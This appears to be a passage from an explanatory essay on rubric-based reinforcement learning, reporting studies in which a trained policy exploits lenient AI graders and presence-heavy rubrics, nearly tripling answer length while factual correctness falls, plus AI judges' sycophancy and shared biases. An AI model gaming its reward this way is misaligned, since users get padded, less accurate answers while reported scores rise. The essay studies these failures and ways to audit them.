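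### How a rubric can reward length without mentioning it

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using rubrics from an automatically written collection. One set of training runs used GPT-4o-mini to check answers against the criteria, and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as an independent panel.

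The first problem was loose grading. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The graders often accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited a claim the response only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A better grader therefore reduces the errors a policy can exploit, but a second grader may well miss the same things.

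The rubrics can also reward longer responses, even though no criterion mentions length and the grader has no preference for it. In a sample of 12,956 medical criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Adding text can satisfy more of the criteria that reward presence, and it rarely loses credit for those already satisfied.

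Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no false claims. An extra sentence has a 10% chance of supplying a missing fact and a 5% chance of introducing the first false claim. The sentence raises the expected score by 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 points, so the policy should add it. If making no false claims were worth three points instead, the sentence would lower the expected score by 0.05 points.

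Training with the stronger grader had the effect one would expect from such a rubric. The panel gave the ratings in the table on a scale from 1 to 7, without seeing the rubric.

| Medical questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Presence criteria satisfied | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence criteria satisfied | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Average length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 |
| Panel rating for completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
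| Panel rating for factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Panel rating for conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Panel rating overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Presence criteria account for almost all of the rise in the rubric score. When the researchers compared responses to the same question at different points in training, they found that response length had a correlation of 0.53 with satisfaction of presence criteria and zero with satisfaction of absence criteria.

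The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The instructions for the second comparison included conciseness as a criterion and a rule to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, so the judges were still applying written standards that counted against long answers. This could explain some of the reversal, but not why all three judges also found more factual errors. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the rubrics and longer answers as a correlation because they did not train a policy on a rebalanced rubric.

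Rubrics that people write also give more weight to presence criteria than to absence criteria, but the imbalance is smaller. In HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from physicians, presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%. The difference suggests that having a model write the rubric strengthens the incentive for length. But HealthBench was built for evaluation rather than training, and the researchers didn't train a policy on the physicians' rubrics, so the size of the effect is unknown.

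Some newer methods try to limit these problems. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. *Rubric Dropout* measures how much a policy overfits to its training judge by comparing that judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in rubrics before training. Random dropout would probably do little about length, because if 90% of the weight rewards presence, about 90% of the weight in a typical random subset will too.

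### Why the unwritten part could grow

Replacing many human judges with one model removes the averaging across judges. Suppose the weights individual annotators give to length vary around a common average with a standard deviation of 0.3. If MultiPref's 227 evaluators contributed equally, their combined weight would typically be within about 0.02 of that average. A single AI judge whose weight came from the same distribution would typically be off by 0.3, and the average of three independent AI judges by 0.17.

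AI judges are not fully independent either. Cao and colleagues estimated the weights that 21 judges gave to different attributes and found an average correlation of 0.61 between judges. Using several judges would cancel some of their individual leanings but not the ones they share. In the constitution experiment, the sycophancy weights differed in sign, so they would partly cancel. Both graders in the rubric experiment made the same kinds of mistake, so combining their grades would not remove those errors.

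Judges can still apply their own priorities when given written criteria. In the study by Cao and colleagues, two judges who agreed on at least 20 attributes and disagreed on none still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases. Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, and Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness. If a rubric lists these qualities without weights, the judge decides how much each one counts. Buyl and colleagues found that models often rank principles differently from annotators.

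Models also learn from one another's outputs. A preference that enters one model's responses can return through fine-tuning data, as happened with goblins, or through a judge that favours models trained on its own output. Suppose each generation adds a new preference of size b and inherits a fraction λ of the previous one:

next preference = b + λ × current preference

If λ is below 1, the preference levels off at b/(1 − λ). With b = 0.3, that limit is 0.6 when λ = 0.5 and 3 when λ = 0.9. Reuse can therefore make a preference much larger even when its growth is bounded. OpenAI's goblin data aren't detailed enough to estimate λ.

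### Why the unwritten part could shrink

Automated judges are much easier to audit than people. Cao and colleagues collected 182.7 million judgements from AI judges on 50,013 response pairs, but the human part of their study included only seven people and 23 cases. Researchers can also ask a fresh copy of a model the same question without the user's opinion, as in the sycophancy test. They can't do this with a person who has already read the opinion, because that person can't forget it.

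Separate weights also make it easier to correct what an audit finds. Cao and colleagues left each judge's attribute scores unchanged and fitted new weights to outside reference labels, some from people and some from AI or benchmarks. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With the same six attributes, fitted weights did better than a rubric prompt for three of the four judges tested and about equally well for the fourth. The new weights reproduce any preferences in the reference labels, so refitting helps correct an unwritten preference only if it is absent from those labels.

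Longer specifications can write down some preferences that would otherwise stay implicit. A model can apply 89 criteria to every response at scale, which a developer can't easily ask a crowd-worker to do. In the constitution experiment, Gemma produced about 2.35 million criterion scores. But more criteria also mean more chances to misread one, and a model that chooses which behaviours to list is making a judgement that the original text did not make.

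Audits have limits, too. Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on a fixed set of responses can miss bias substitution. An AI auditor may also share the blind spots of the judge it audits. Mahmoud and colleagues developed a check that needs no outside judge. It takes the responses the policy writes when it sees the rubric and measures how likely the policy is to write them without it. This measure correlated with the panel's rubric scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and showed when training with the weak grader had stopped helping. But it uses the rubric as its standard, so it would not reveal a preference that comes from something the rubric omits.

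### Absolute size, relative size and visibility

The unwritten part can grow in absolute terms while becoming a smaller share of the reward. AI judges can apply written principles more consistently than human annotators, and more consistent labels produce larger score differences. Suppose automation doubles the weight on the written criteria and raises the weight on length by a third. As in the earlier example, the two features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the training penalty β is 0.5.

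| | Weight on written criteria | Weight on length | Length's share of the variance in reward | Rise in length after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 1 | 0.3 | 8% | 0.6 |
| AI labels | 2 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.8 |

Users would notice longer answers, even though length's share of the reward has halved. If the developer rescaled the second reward to have the same overall spread as the first, length would rise by only 0.41. The absolute size of a preference therefore means little unless we know how strongly the developer optimises the reward.

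A preference can become visible without changing in size. Gemma's rankings already favored sycophancy before anyone fitted weights to the 89 criteria. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings could have learned the preference without revealing it. The rubric made the preference visible, and its size stayed the same until the researchers changed the weight.

A rubric can also make it seem that everything a reward favors has been written down. Anyone can read the criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues used, and most of them reward something useful in a medical answer. But readers will see that the criteria also favor length only if they add up how much of the weight rewards including things, or notice that the answers have nearly tripled in length.
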